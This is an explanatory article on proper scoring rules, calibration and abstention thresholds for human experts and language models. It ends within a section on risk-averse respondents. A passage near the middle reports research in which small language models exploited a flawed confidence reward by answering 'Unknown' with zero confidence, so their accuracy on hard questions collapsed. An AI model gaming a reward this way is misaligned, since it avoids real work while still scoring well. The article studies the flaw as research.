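# Scoring Confidence and Abstention in the Judgements of Experts and AI Systems

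## Answers, confidence reports and abstentions

Scoring confidence means grading a judgement on how well its stated certainty fits what turns out to be true, as well as on whether the answer was right. Weather forecasters developed the first widely used scores of this kind in the mid-twentieth century. Examiners, forecasting tournaments and developers of language models (AI systems that produce text in reply to a question) have since adopted the same scores or similar ones. The respondent, who may be a person or an AI system, can give an answer, attach a probability to it, or decline to answer. The points for each option determine whether an unsure respondent scores better by admitting uncertainty.

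Suppose someone asks a volcanologist and a language model what year Mount Tambora, in Indonesia, had its great eruption. Either could answer "1815", which is correct. Either could also answer "1815, with probability 0.9", which combines a claim, that the eruption happened in 1815, with a number for how likely the claim is to be true. Other possible replies are an interval, such as "between 1810 and 1820, with probability 0.9", and "I don't know". Each of these is a "report", which means whatever the respondent states. Resolution is the later step of settling the correct answer by a rule that the questioner chose beforehand. For Tambora, the rule could be to check a reference book.

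Someone who has read three books on the eruption and someone who half remembers the date of Waterloo may both answer "1815", and the answer alone doesn't distinguish them. An honestly stated probability can. Intervals also need to be judged by their width, since "between the years 1 and 2000" contains the true date but is useless. About nine in ten of a respondent's 90% intervals should contain the true value, and among respondents who meet that standard, the one with the narrower intervals is preferable.

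### Three kinds of non-answer

An abstention is a deliberate choice not to answer, which the scorer counts separately from a wrong answer. Coverage is the share of questions that a respondent answers. Plain accuracy is the share of all questions answered correctly. Under this measure, an abstention scores zero, just as a wrong answer does, so guessing instead of abstaining can raise a respondent's score but never lower it.

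"I can't answer that" may mean different things. The respondent may not know the answer, as when the year of an eruption is on record but the respondent can't recall it.

Some questions have no answer that anyone could give. Nobody recorded who first heard Tambora erupt, for example, so a respondent who replies that this question is unanswerable is correct. That reply is a judgement about the question, and it can be wrong. It would be an error if the question were what year Tambora erupted, because the year is known.

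A respondent may also know the answer but work under a policy that forbids giving it. A volcanologist at a government observatory may have orders to leave eruption warnings to the press office. A developer may have trained a language model to refuse questions about making explosives. Such a refusal is not evidence of whether the respondent knows the answer.

Confusing the different reasons for not answering can distort a result considerably. Suppose a test has 100 questions, 10 of which have no answer, and a model replies "I can't answer that" 20 times. It does so on those 10, on 4 that its developer's policy rules out, and on 6 where it fails to produce an answer that exists. A scorer who marks all 20 as wrong denies the model credit for 10 correct judgements. A scorer who counts all 20 as "doesn't know" reports coverage of 80%, although the model answered 80 of the 86 questions that were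 both answerable and permitted, or 93%. Because the wording of the replies doesn't distinguish these cases, whoever writes the test has to label the unanswerable questions in advance and count policy refusals separately.

### Two scores for a stated probability

Two formulas are mostly used to score the probability p that a respondent gave to a claim, once the claim has been resolved as true or false. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, (p − o)², where o is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the respondent gave to the actual outcome, which is ln(p) if the claim is true and ln(1 − p) if it is false. Higher scores are better, and the best possible score is 0 because logarithms of numbers below 1 are negative.

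| Report | Claim turns out | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | true | 0.01 | −0.105 |
| 0.9 | false | 0.81 | −2.303 |
| 0.6 | true | 0.16 | −0.511 |
| 0.6 | false | 0.36 | −0.916 |

Raising a reported probability from 0.6 to 0.9 improves the Brier score by 0.15 if the claim is true and worsens it by 0.45 if the claim is false. A respondent therefore gets a better expected Brier score from reporting 0.9 than 0.6 only if it believes the claim with probability above 0.75. On the logarithmic score, the break-even point is about 0.77. Both scores are strictly proper scoring rules, which means that a respondent gets the best expected score only by reporting the probability it believes.

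The Brier and logarithmic scores differ sharply near certainty. If a claim proves false, reports of 0.99 and 0.999 get almost the same Brier score, 0.980 and 0.998. Their logarithmic scores are −4.6 and −6.9, and a report of 1 gets minus infinity. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024) recommends the logarithmic score where the person asking cares about the difference between very low and extremely low probabilities. For many everyday questions nobody cares about that difference, and an infinite penalty for one careless report of certainty may seem too harsh.

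The Brier score was devised to address a problem at the US Weather Bureau. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) observed that forecasters could end up gaming the grading system, since it was often easier to work out which forecast would score well than to work out the weather. His formula added the squared differences for every category, including both rain and no rain, so the score runs from 0 to 2. For a yes-or-no event, it is exactly twice the figure in the table above. Both versions remain in use, so readers need to know which one a publication uses to interpret its Brier scores.

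Brier tried the score on ten forecasts of rain, in a stretch when it rained three times. The forecaster scored 0.19 on the original scale. Someone who couldn't tell one day from another, but knew the rate in advance and said 0.3 every time, would have scored 0.42. Using a climate average of 0.2 instead would have given 0.44. The Bureau then used the score for several months on rain forecasts for six-hour periods. There was some grumbling at first, which Brier attributed partly to the forecasters' disillusionment at finding how rarely they could predict rain with any confidence.

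The logarithmic score goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who lectured to the Royal Statistical Society in September 1951 on a method for encouraging people to make accurate probability estimates. He published the lecture in 1952 as *Rational Decisions* (reprinted 1992), and suggested that the British Met Office's funding should vary with the score. *Evaluating Probabilistic Forecasts Using Information Theory* (Roulston and Smith, 2002) interprets the score as the length of a message. Suppose a friend has seen the forecast but not the outcome, and you have agreed on the most efficient code that the forecast allows. The score, with its sign reversed and logarithms taken to base 2, is the number of bits you must send to tell your friend what happened. After a forecast of 0.9 for rain, "it rained" takes 0.15 bits and "it stayed dry" takes 3.3. An outcome with a forecast probability of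 zero has no code, and Roulston and Smith advise forecasters to replace zeros with small probabilities.

Among public forecasting sites, Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score, according to the review *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025).

### Calibration and discrimination

A single score combines two abilities, calibration and discrimination, that a respondent can have separately. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. For example, about 70% of the claims that a calibrated respondent gives a probability of 70% are true. Discrimination is how well the stated probabilities separate true claims from false ones.

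Papers on language models often measure calibration by the expected calibration error. To compute it, one sorts the reports into bins by stated probability (0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on) and finds the gap in each bin between the average stated probability and the share of claims that were true. The error is the average size of these gaps, weighted by the number of reports in each bin, so zero is best. The result depends somewhat on the choice of bins, and when a bin has few reports, chance alone will produce a gap. A common measure of discrimination is the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen true claim got a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means no discrimination and 1 means perfect separation.

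Perfect calibration is easy to achieve without knowing which claims are true. Suppose 30 of 100 claims are true, and a respondent, Anna, knows only this base rate and reports 0.3 for every claim. Exactly 30% of the claims are true, so she is perfectly calibrated and her expected calibration error is zero, but nobody learns anything about any particular claim. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) notes that reliable forecasts, the meteorologists' name for calibrated ones, are not difficult to produce if they need not be informative. Brier had already compared stated with observed frequencies over 85 rain forecasts and warned that a good match would not show how useful the forecasts were, because one also had to know how often the forecaster gave probabilities near 0 or 1.

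In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy found a way to read both abilities off the Brier score. Group the reports by stated probability. Then

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Reliability is the squared gap between each group's stated probability and the share of its claims that were true, averaged over all reports. Despite the name, a smaller value is better. Resolution, where larger is better, is the squared gap between each group's share of true claims and the overall base rate, averaged in the same way. It does not refer here to settling a question. Uncertainty is b(1 − b), where b is the base rate, and it depends only on the questions.

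Two more respondents, Ben and Carla, judge the same 100 claims as Anna. They both consider the same 60 claims doubtful, of which 6 are true, and the other 40 promising, of which 24 are true. Ben reports a confidence of 0.1 for each doubtful claim and 0.6 for each promising one. Carla answers no to the doubtful claims and yes to the promising ones, which amounts to reporting 0 and 1.

| Respondent | Reports | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
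| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anna | 0.3 throughout | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Ben | 0.1 and 0.6 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Carla | 0 and 1 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.22 |

Ben's resolution is 0.6 × (0.1 − 0.3)² + 0.4 × (0.6 − 0.3)² = 0.024 + 0.036 = 0.06. Carla sorted the claims into the same groups, so her resolution and her area under the ROC curve (0.79) are the same as his. But her reliability term is 0.6 × (0 − 0.1)² + 0.4 × (1 − 0.6)² = 0.07, which is larger than her resolution, so she finishes behind Anna, who cannot tell one claim from another. Accuracy would rank Carla ahead of Anna, since Carla is right about 78 claims and Anna about 70, if Anna's 0.3 is read as a "no". Carla's logarithmic score is minus infinity, because 6 of the claims she called impossible were true.

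Carla's problem is much easier to fix than Anna's. Someone with a record of Carla's past answers could replace each of her 0s with 0.1 and each of her 1s with 0.6, which would produce Ben's reports. The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert state the general rule that statistical correction can in principle always repair reliability but cannot improve resolution. This assumes a long enough record and future questions that resemble the old ones. *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* uses this kind of repair, called recalibration, to derive Murphy's terms in a couple of steps. Reliability is the score of the reports as issued minus their score after recalibration (0.22 − 0.15 for Carla), and resolution is the score of the constant base-rate forecast minus the score after recalibration (0.21 − 0.15).

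### Inducing honest reports and ranking respondents

A questioner can announce a score beforehand, to give respondents a reason to report what they believe, or compute one afterwards, to find out who did best. A score announced beforehand needs to be proper. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, say that proper scoring rules encourage forecasters to be honest and to make careful assessments. The obvious scheme, which scores a forecaster by the probability she gave to whatever happened, is not proper. In Neyman's example, a forecaster believes in sun with probability 0.7, cloud with 0.2 and rain with 0.1. She can expect a score of 0.54 if she reports these beliefs, but 0.7 if she claims to be certain of sun. The scheme also ranks Carla and Ben in the wrong order, since Carla would average 0.78 and Ben 0.70.

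Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, gives the two purposes separate names. Consistency is the match between a forecaster's judgement and the forecast she issues, and quality is the match between forecasts and observations. His third term, value, is the benefit to people who act on the forecast. An outsider with a record of forecasts and outcomes can measure quality. Consistency is harder to assess because only the forecaster has access to her own belief. A poor score doesn't show that consistency was missing, since Anna was entirely honest and still scored poorly.

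All strictly proper scores reward honest reports, but they can rank two imperfect respondents differently. Roulston and Smith consider an event whose true probability is 0.25. One model gives it 0.05 and another gives it 0.475. Their expected Brier penalties are 0.228 and 0.238, so the first model ranks higher. Their expected logarithmic penalties are 1.14 and 0.97 bits, so the first model ranks lower. It even does worse than a permanent report of 0.5, whose penalty is always exactly 1 bit. A bookmaker who set odds using the first model should expect to lose money to a gambler who used the second. Neither ranking is a mistake. The logarithmic score heavily penalises a report near zero for an event that happens a quarter of the time, while the Brier score penalises it only lightly, so the choice between them has to depend on how much harm such an error would do.

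Rankings are also unreliable when respondents answer different questions. If Anna gets a set in which only 10 claims in 100 are true and reports 0.1 for each, her Brier score falls to 0.09, which is better than Ben's 0.15 on the harder set. Her skill hasn't improved, and the lower score comes entirely from the uncertainty term. Abstention makes this problem worse because respondents who may decline to answer can partly choose which questions count.

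## How abstention fits the theory of proper scoring rules

A respondent who may decline a question needs to know what declining is worth. Examiners usually set this value by deducting points for wrong answers. A Brier score is an average over abstention tests of this kind, one for every possible deduction. The argument for this starts with a proof that the Brier score is proper.

### Why honest reports get the best Brier score

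Let p be the probability that the respondent believes, q the probability that it reports, and y the outcome, 1 or 0. By the respondent's own lights, the expected Brier penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the report. The second term is zero when q = p and positive otherwise, so the honest report is the unique best one and the score is strictly proper. A respondent who believes 0.6 adds 0.09 to its expected penalty by reporting either 0.9 or 0.3. The expected logarithmic score is p ln(q) + (1 − p) ln(1 − q). Its slope in q is p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is positive below p and negative above it, so the expected score is again best at q = p.

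The proof assumes that the respondent wants the highest expected score. Someone who dislikes risk may do better by misreporting.

There are infinitely many other strictly proper scores, and one construction yields all of them. It is easier to follow if higher scores are better, which is the convention of Gneiting and Raftery, although most of the recent literature treats scores as losses, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*. The Brier score then becomes −(q − y)². Take a convex function G on the interval from 0 to 1, meaning one whose graph never dips below any of its tangent lines, and define

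S(q, y) = G(q) + G′(q)(y − q).

The score is the height of the tangent to G at the reported probability q, measured at 1 if the claim is true and at 0 if it is false. The expected score is the height of this tangent at p. Since the tangent never rises above the curve, the expected score is at most G(p), and the respondent achieves this by reporting q = p. If G has no straight stretches, no other report does as well.

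Conversely, apart from technical exceptions, every proper score for a yes-or-no claim comes from some convex function G, where G(p) is the score an honest respondent with belief p expects. For a fixed report, the expected score is a straight line in p. Under a proper score, the honest report's line is the highest at each p, so G is the upper edge of a family of straight lines, which is always convex. For the Brier score, G(p) = −p(1 − p), and for the logarithmic score, G(p) = p ln(p) + (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

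John McCarthy stated this characterisation in 1956 and Leonard Savage developed it in 1971. Gneiting and Raftery gave a version that covers outcomes of any kind, such as tomorrow's temperature. Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues write Savage's form as a loss in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015). The loss is the gap, at the actual outcome, between the curve and the tangent. With the curve G(p) = p², that gap is the squared error.

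### The threshold for answering

Now take a test that asks for an answer and no probability. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. A respondent who thinks its best answer has probability p of being correct expects p − L(1 − p) points from giving it. That is more than 0 when

p > L/(1 + L).

The right-hand side is the confidence threshold t. Solving for the penalty gives L = t/(1 − t), so thresholds of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99 need penalties of 1, 9 and 99, respectively.

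An examiner can produce the same incentive without deducting anything, by giving 1 for a correct answer, t for an abstention and 0 for a mistake. Answering has an expected score of p, and abstaining always scores t. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that subtracting t from each of these scores and dividing by 1 − t gives the first set. They used the second version in their tests of language models because they consider it easier to understand. If abstaining earns 75% credit, it is fairly obvious that one should answer only when more than 75% sure.

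*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) uses a third scale, on which the expected score of answering is p − t.

| Scale | Correct | Abstain | Wrong | At t = 0.75 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Error penalty | 1 | 0 | −t/(1 − t) | 1, 0, −3 |
| Credit for abstaining | 1 | t | 0 | 1, 0.75, 0 |
| Centred on abstaining | 1 − t | 0 | −t | 0.25, 0, −0.75 |

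With t = 0.75, a respondent who is 80% sure expects 0.8 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.2 points from answering on the first scale, and a respondent who is 70% sure expects to lose 0.2. On the second scale, they expect 0.8 and 0.7 points from answering, compared with 0.75 from abstaining. On the third, they expect 0.05 and −0.05 from answering. On all three scales, the first respondent should answer and the second should abstain.

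In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) credits the rule to C. K. Chow's 1970 work on pattern recognition, where a "reject" is a refusal to classify an input. The rule also gives the fewest expected errors for any given coverage. A respondent that answered one question at p = 0.6 and skipped another at p = 0.8 could swap the two and answer just as many questions with fewer expected errors.

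Terven and colleagues note that the average score on the third scale equals coverage × (accuracy on the answered questions − t). To outscore a respondent that always abstains, a respondent must therefore have an accuracy above t on the questions it answers. A positive score doesn't show that it applied the threshold to each question, however. For example, a respondent that answers 60 out of 100 questions at t = 0.75 and gets 48 right (80%) scores 48 × 0.25 − 12 × 0.75 = 3 points. If ten of those answers were hunches and only four of them were right, it would have scored 6.5 points by abstaining on those ten questions.

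An outsider can't observe p, but Moon derives two checks that don't require it. If a respondent follows the rule and its beliefs don't depend on the announced threshold, its coverage cannot rise when t rises, and it cannot decline a question at t = 0.5 but answer it at t = 0.9. A respondent that fails either check is therefore not complying with the rule. Passing both doesn't establish compliance, since a respondent that answers everything at every threshold also passes.

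### The Brier score as an average over thresholds

A respondent who reports a confidence q in an answer in effect tells the questioner to answer on its behalf in each of these tests where t is below q, and to abstain in the rest. The questioner can therefore score the reported confidence by running the tests.

If a respondent who reports 0.6 takes 100 tests on Terven's scale, with thresholds of 0.005, 0.015 and so on up to 0.995, it answers the 60 tests whose thresholds are below 0.6. Those thresholds average 0.3. If the answer is correct, the respondent earns 60 × 0.7 = 42 points, or 0.42 per test. If it is wrong, the respondent loses 60 × 0.3 = 18 points, or 0.18 per test. Doubling these figures gives 0.84 and −0.36, which equal 1 − 0.16 and 0 − 0.36. Here 0.16 and 0.36 are the Brier penalties for a report of 0.6 when the claim is true and when it is false.

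With a continuous range of thresholds, the average is an integral. An answer scores y − t on the test with threshold t, so

2 ∫₀^q (y − t) dt = 2qy − q² = y − (q − y)².

The last step uses y² = y, which holds when y is 0 or 1. The result is y, a point for being correct, minus the Brier penalty. A respondent with perfect knowledge would score y, because it would answer on every test when its answer was right and on none when it was wrong. The Brier penalty is therefore the amount by which a respondent falls short of the score it would get with perfect knowledge.

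This also shows why misreporting lowers the expected score. If the respondent believes 0.6 and reports 0.9, it enters the tests with thresholds t between 0.6 and 0.9 and expects to lose t − 0.6 on each. The average loss is 0.15 over three-tenths of the tests, or 0.045, which doubles to 0.09. That equals (q − p)². Reporting 0.3 would lower the expected score by the same amount, because the respondent would stay out of tests with thresholds between 0.3 and 0.6, on which it expected to gain.

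A single test is also a proper score for a reported confidence, but not a strictly proper one. At t = 0.75, a respondent whose confidence is 0.8 does equally well by reporting 0.76, 0.8 or 1, because it answers in each case. Tests at 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 separate reports into only four bands. Reporting one's true confidence becomes the only best policy when the thresholds cover the whole range, because any different report then changes the decision on some test.

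The thresholds can also be weighted unequally. Mark Schervish showed in 1989 that the proper scores for yes-or-no claims are exactly the weighted mixtures of threshold tests, with a weight of zero or more on each t. Ehm and colleagues also credit the result to Shuford, Albert and Massengill (1966). The weight at t is G″(t), the second derivative of the convex function from the general construction. For the Brier score, the weight is 2 at every t. For the logarithmic score, it is 1/(t(1 − t)), which is 4 at t = 0.5 and about 101 at t = 0.99. The two scores differ greatly near certainty because the logarithmic score puts great weight on tests where one mistake cancels out 99 correct answers, and on tests at the opposite extreme, where an answer is worth giving even with a 1 in 100 chance of being right.

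Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) derived 2qy − q² this way in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*. They treated t as the risk tolerance of an unknown user and averaged over a uniform distribution of users. Using a distribution concentrated on users who tolerate almost any risk and users who tolerate almost none, they obtained a form of logarithmic score. They had to cut off the extremes to keep this score finite.

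The choice among the three scales makes no difference at a single threshold, but it matters when scores are averaged over thresholds. A uniform average over thresholds t on the error-penalty scale gives q for a correct answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. This score is also strictly proper, but a wrong answer reported at 0.99 loses 3.6 points, compared with 0.98 under y − (q − y)², because penalties on the error-penalty scale grow without limit as t approaches 1. High thresholds also account for most of the penalty in a benchmark that adds up results at penalties of 1, 3 and 9, where a model that answers at all three thresholds loses 9 of every 13 penalty points at the highest one.

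Breaking a score up by threshold also shows when a ranking depends on the choice of score. Take again the 100 claims for which Anna reported 0.3 throughout, Ben 0.1 or 0.6, and Carla 0 or 1. Let a reader accept every claim whose reported probability exceeds t, gaining 1 − t for each true one and losing t for each false one. The reader's total is:

| Threshold t | Using Anna's reports | Using Ben's | Using Carla's |
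| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 25 | 25 | 22 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 16 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0 | −6 |

Carla's reports are more useful than Anna's to readers with thresholds between 0.1 and 0.6, and less useful to everyone else. Which of the two ranks higher depends on how much weight a score gives to each threshold. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, which puts Anna narrowly ahead. Ben's reports are at least as good as both of the others at every threshold, so he finishes first under every strictly proper score. Ehm and colleagues recommend plotting average scores against the threshold before comparing forecasters, in a chart they call a Murphy diagram. If one forecaster's curve is better at every threshold, the choice of proper score doesn't change who ranks first.

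### When the respondent also chooses the answer

The proofs so far assume the claim is fixed. A respondent to an open question chooses both the claim and the confidence, and may prefer a claim that is easy to be calibrated about. Under the Brier penalty alone, an honest respondent with belief p in its claim expects a penalty of p(1 − p), which is zero at p = 0. It can therefore get a perfect score by assigning probability 0 to an answer it knows is wrong. For example, if asked for the year of Tambora's eruption, it can reply "1066, with probability 0".

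Adding a point for a correct answer removes the problem. The expected reward for an honest report is then p − p(1 − p) = p². If the respondent gives 1815 a probability of 0.6 and 1816 a probability of 0.3, the expected reward is 0.36 for answering "1815" and 0.09 for answering "1816". Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) proved in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that the expected reward is highest when the respondent gives the most likely answer and reports their confidence honestly. They used this reward to train a language model.

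The logarithmic score does not work as well as the Brier penalty here, although it is also strictly proper. With it, the expected reward becomes p + p ln(p) + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is 0 at p = 0 but 0.2 − 0.322 − 0.179, or about −0.30, at p = 0.2. A respondent whose best answer has a 20% chance of being right therefore does better by giving an answer it knows is wrong and reporting 0% confidence. The table gives the expected reward of an honest report under four schemes, the last of which is the uniform average on the error-penalty scale.

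| Probability that the answer is correct | Brier penalty only | Correctness minus Brier penalty | Correctness plus logarithmic score | Average on the error-penalty scale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | −0.16 | 0.04 | −0.30 | 0.02 |
| 0.4 | −0.24 | 0.16 | −0.27 | 0.09 |
| 0.6 | −0.24 | 0.36 | −0.07 | 0.23 |
| 0.8 | −0.16 | 0.64 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

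In the fourth column, the sure mistake scores better than any real attempt whose chance of being correct is below about 0.648. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) calculated this threshold in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*. The respondent still reports its confidence honestly, but it no longer has any reason to look for the right answer to a hard question.

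A scheme is safe exactly when, at every reported confidence, a correct answer scores at least as much as a wrong one. A small rise in p changes the honest respondent's expected reward by making the correct outcome more likely and by moving the report. The second effect is zero to first order because the honest report is the best one. So the expected reward rises with p exactly when a correct answer scores more than a wrong one at that report. Correctness plus the logarithmic score violates the condition at low confidence. At a reported confidence of 0.1, a correct answer gets 1 + ln(0.1) = −1.30, while a wrong answer gets ln(0.9) = −0.11.

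For the Brier version, the difference in reward between a right and a wrong answer at report q is 1 − (1 − 2q) = 2q, which is never negative but is zero at q = 0. If the designer doubles the Brier penalty, the expected reward becomes p(2p − 1), and an answer that is certain to be wrong earns more than one with a probability between 0 and 0.5 of being right. Tan and colleagues show that a multiplier of at most 1 is safe. Damani and colleagues prove that any proper score with a bounded gap between right and wrong answers is safe if the reward for correctness is large enough. For the logarithmic score, the gap at report q is ln((1 − q)/q), which grows without limit as q approaches 0, so no finite reward for correctness is large enough. A designer can solve this by restricting the allowed reports. Multiplying the logarithmic term by 1/ln(202), or about 0.19, makes the scheme safe for confidences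 above 1/203.

A wrong answer can never earn more than 0 on any abstention test, so no weighting of the tests can make it attractive to give an answer that is sure to be wrong. Tan and colleagues prove that every such weighting gives a reward that is proper and favours the most likely answer. The reward in the last column of the table, for example, has an unlimited penalty for confident errors, as the logarithmic score does, yet it rises steadily with p. The problem with the logarithmic version is therefore its equally harsh treatment of correct answers given with low confidence, not its harshness towards confident errors.

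Tan and colleagues also trained small language models on these rewards to see whether they would exploit the flaw. One experiment used questions about supplied passages, some of which the researchers had removed. On the hard questions, a model with 3 billion parameters reached 21% accuracy when trained for correctness alone, 20% with correctness minus the Brier penalty, 10% with the doubled Brier penalty and 2% with the logarithmic version. Some replies were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. On one set of mathematics problems, accuracy under the logarithmic version fell almost to zero at every level of difficulty, but on another it fell by only 2 to 6 percentage points. A flawed reward gives a higher score for the exploit, but whether models learn it in training seems to depend on the questions.

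### A price for skipping a forecast

Under correctness minus the Brier penalty, an honest answer has an expected reward of p², which is never below 0. If abstaining earns 0, the respondent gains nothing by it, because stating low confidence already limits the penalty for a wrong answer. A forecaster, by contrast, doesn't choose the claim, gets no point for its being true, and has an expected penalty of p(1 − p) even with an honest report. The organizer of a forecasting contest that allows skipping must therefore decide what penalty a skip receives.

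If skipping carries a fixed penalty of k on the Brier scale, a forecaster who believes an event has probability p should skip when the expected penalty from forecasting, p(1 − p), exceeds k. With k = 0.16, the two penalties are equal at p = 0.2 and p = 0.8. A forecaster who believes 0.5 expects a penalty of 0.25 from forecasting and should skip, while one who believes 0.9 expects 0.09 and should forecast. The skipping range runs from ½ − √(¼ − k) to ½ + √(¼ − k). A smaller k widens this range, and at k = 0.09 it runs from 0.1 to 0.9. At k = 0.25 it shrinks to the single point 0.5, where the forecaster is indifferent. Skipping is then never strictly better than forecasting, because reporting 0.5 guarantees a penalty of exactly 0.25.

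The skipped range lies in the middle because a low probability for a given claim is informative. A forecaster who gives a claim a probability of 0.05 is confident that it is false. But when a respondent picks its own answer, a low probability means that it has no good answer. The two rules agree when the forecaster must answer yes or no, because the better answer then has probability p or 1 − p, whichever is larger. Skipping at k = 0.16 is then the same policy as abstaining at t = 0.8.

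A skip option with a fixed penalty gives forecasters no reason to misstate their beliefs. Those who forecast still do best by reporting their true probability p, and those who skip do so because their beliefs are near the middle. The questioner loses information, however, because a skip doesn't show whether the forecaster believed 0.25 or 0.75. This reasoning doesn't carry over to scoring that leaves skipped questions out of a forecaster's average, because the penalty for a skip then depends on the rest of the forecaster's record.

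An organiser can also fill each blank with a default forecast and score that. If the default is the base rate b, a forecaster with belief p who skips expects a penalty of p(1 − p) + (p − b)², which is higher than the expected penalty for forecasting p unless p = b. People with nothing to add to the base rate can then leave the question blank without worsening their expected score, and everyone else has a reason to forecast.

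### Who should set the threshold

In a real decision, the consequences determine t. Meteorologists use a model in which a precaution has a fixed cost and prevents a larger loss if bad weather arrives. The precaution is worth taking when the probability of bad weather exceeds the cost divided by the loss, and Ehm and colleagues note that the threshold in Schervish's mixture has exactly this meaning. The ratio depends on the cost and loss to the person who would bear them, and the respondent often doesn't know it.

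Kalai and colleagues also argue that no single penalty suits every question put to a language model. Making up the expansion of an acronym does less harm than making up the load limit of a lift. They criticise a score of +1 for correct answers and −1 for wrong ones because its threshold of 0.5 isn't appropriate everywhere, though they prefer it to plain accuracy, whose threshold is 0. They propose stating the penalty in the question. This works for a benchmark, where the tester can choose any threshold t and vary it. In ordinary use, as they acknowledge, people rarely attach a threshold to their questions.

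If nobody states t, a designer who trains a model with one fixed penalty chooses a threshold for all of its users. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) raises this objection to fixed abstention rewards. It also objects that if the model states a confidence instead, someone must supply an outside rule to turn the number into a decision. For a user who knows how she weighs errors against abstentions, that rule is just a comparison of q with t.

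A simple example shows how much users can lose when a respondent's threshold for abstaining differs from their own threshold for acting. Assume that a calibrated respondent's probabilities of being correct are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that a user with threshold t gains 1 − t from acting on a correct answer and loses t from acting on a wrong one. A user with a threshold of 0.5 who sees the probabilities gains 0.125 per question on average. If the respondent instead abstains below 0.75 and gives answers without probabilities above it, she gains only 0.094, because she never sees the answers between 0.5 and 0.75 that she would have acted on. A user with a threshold of 0.9 gains 0.005 when she sees the probabilities. Without them, she loses 0.006 if she acts on every answer given, so she would do better to ignore the respondent.

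A reader can convert a stated probability into an abstention at any threshold t, but can't recover the probability from an abstention. At t = 0.75, a respondent who is 74% sure of an answer and one who is 5% sure both abstain. A decision-maker who could pay for a second opinion would want to know which respondent she had. She could also use the respondent's record to recalibrate a stated probability, but not a blank. The case for abstention is strongest where readers will act on any answer they see and ignore the stated probability. Whoever decides which answers to show them then has to choose t for them.

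## When honest reporting stops paying

The proof that honest reporting gives the best expected score under a proper score assumes a respondent that cares only about that expected score, answers every question, holds one definite probability for each claim and already has all the information it will ever have. It also assumes that the questioner records outcomes correctly. Real respondents often differ from the assumed one. Some can do better by misreporting or skipping questions, and others have too little reason to find out more.

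### Respondents who dislike risk

Suppose a volcanologist reports a probability r that a certain volcano will erupt this year, and a questioner pays her 100 × (1 − (r − y)²) dollars, where y is 1 if it erupts and 0 if it doesn't. She believes the probability is 0.8.

| Report | Payment if it erupts | Payment if it doesn't | Average, given her belief |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | $96.00 | $36.00 | $84.00 |
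| 0.74 | $93.24 | $45.24 | $83.64 |
| 0.5 | $75.00 | $75.00 | $75.00 |

Reporting 0.74 costs her 36 cents on average but adds more than $9 to her payment in the bad case. If she values a sum of money at its square root, an extra dollar matters more to her when she has less money, and her best report is about 0.74. She would likewise report a belief of 0.6 as 0.58 and a belief of 0.9 as 0.83. A questioner who took these reports as her actual beliefs would conclude that she was underconfident.

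The general condition comes from setting the slope of her expected utility to zero. If u′ is the value of one more dollar, her best report r satisfies

p/(1 − p) = [r/(1 − r)] × [u′(payment if false)/u′(payment if true)].

When r is above 0.5, the payment is lower if the claim is false, so a risk-averse respondent values an extra dollar more in that case. This makes the last factor greater than 1, so r must be below p. *Incentive-Compatible Elicitation of Quantiles* (Kiefer, 2016) concludes that proper scores typically don't produce accurate assessments from risk-averse experts.

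Experimenters have also found that people with moderate beliefs often report exactly 0.5, which a smooth dislike of risk wouldn't explain. Offerman and Palley (2016), in *Lossed in translation*, show that loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, can account for both patterns. Suppose a respondent measures gains and losses from the sure $75 and counts each dollar lost as two. Moving her report slightly above 0.5 adds a small amount if the claim is true and subtracts nearly the same amount if it is false. She gains from the move only if p > 2(1 − p), so by symmetry any belief between 1/3 and 2/3 leads to a report of 0.5. The upper limit of 2/3 is also the confidence threshold for an error penalty of 2, because counting losses double has the same effect as that penalty.

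One fix is to pay respondents in lottery tickets. *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation* (Hossain and Okui, 2009) describes a general version. The respondent reports r, the claim resolves, and the questioner draws a number K at random between 0 and 1. The respondent wins a fixed prize if the Brier penalty (r − y)² is less than K, and a smaller prize or nothing otherwise. The chance of winning is therefore 1 − (r − y)². For the volcanologist, reporting an honest 0.8 gives an 84% chance of the prize, and reporting 0.74 gives 83.64%. Because there are only two possible prizes, she does best by maximising her chance of the better one, even if she dislikes risk. She doesn't have to maximise expected utility, but her beliefs must behave like probabilities.

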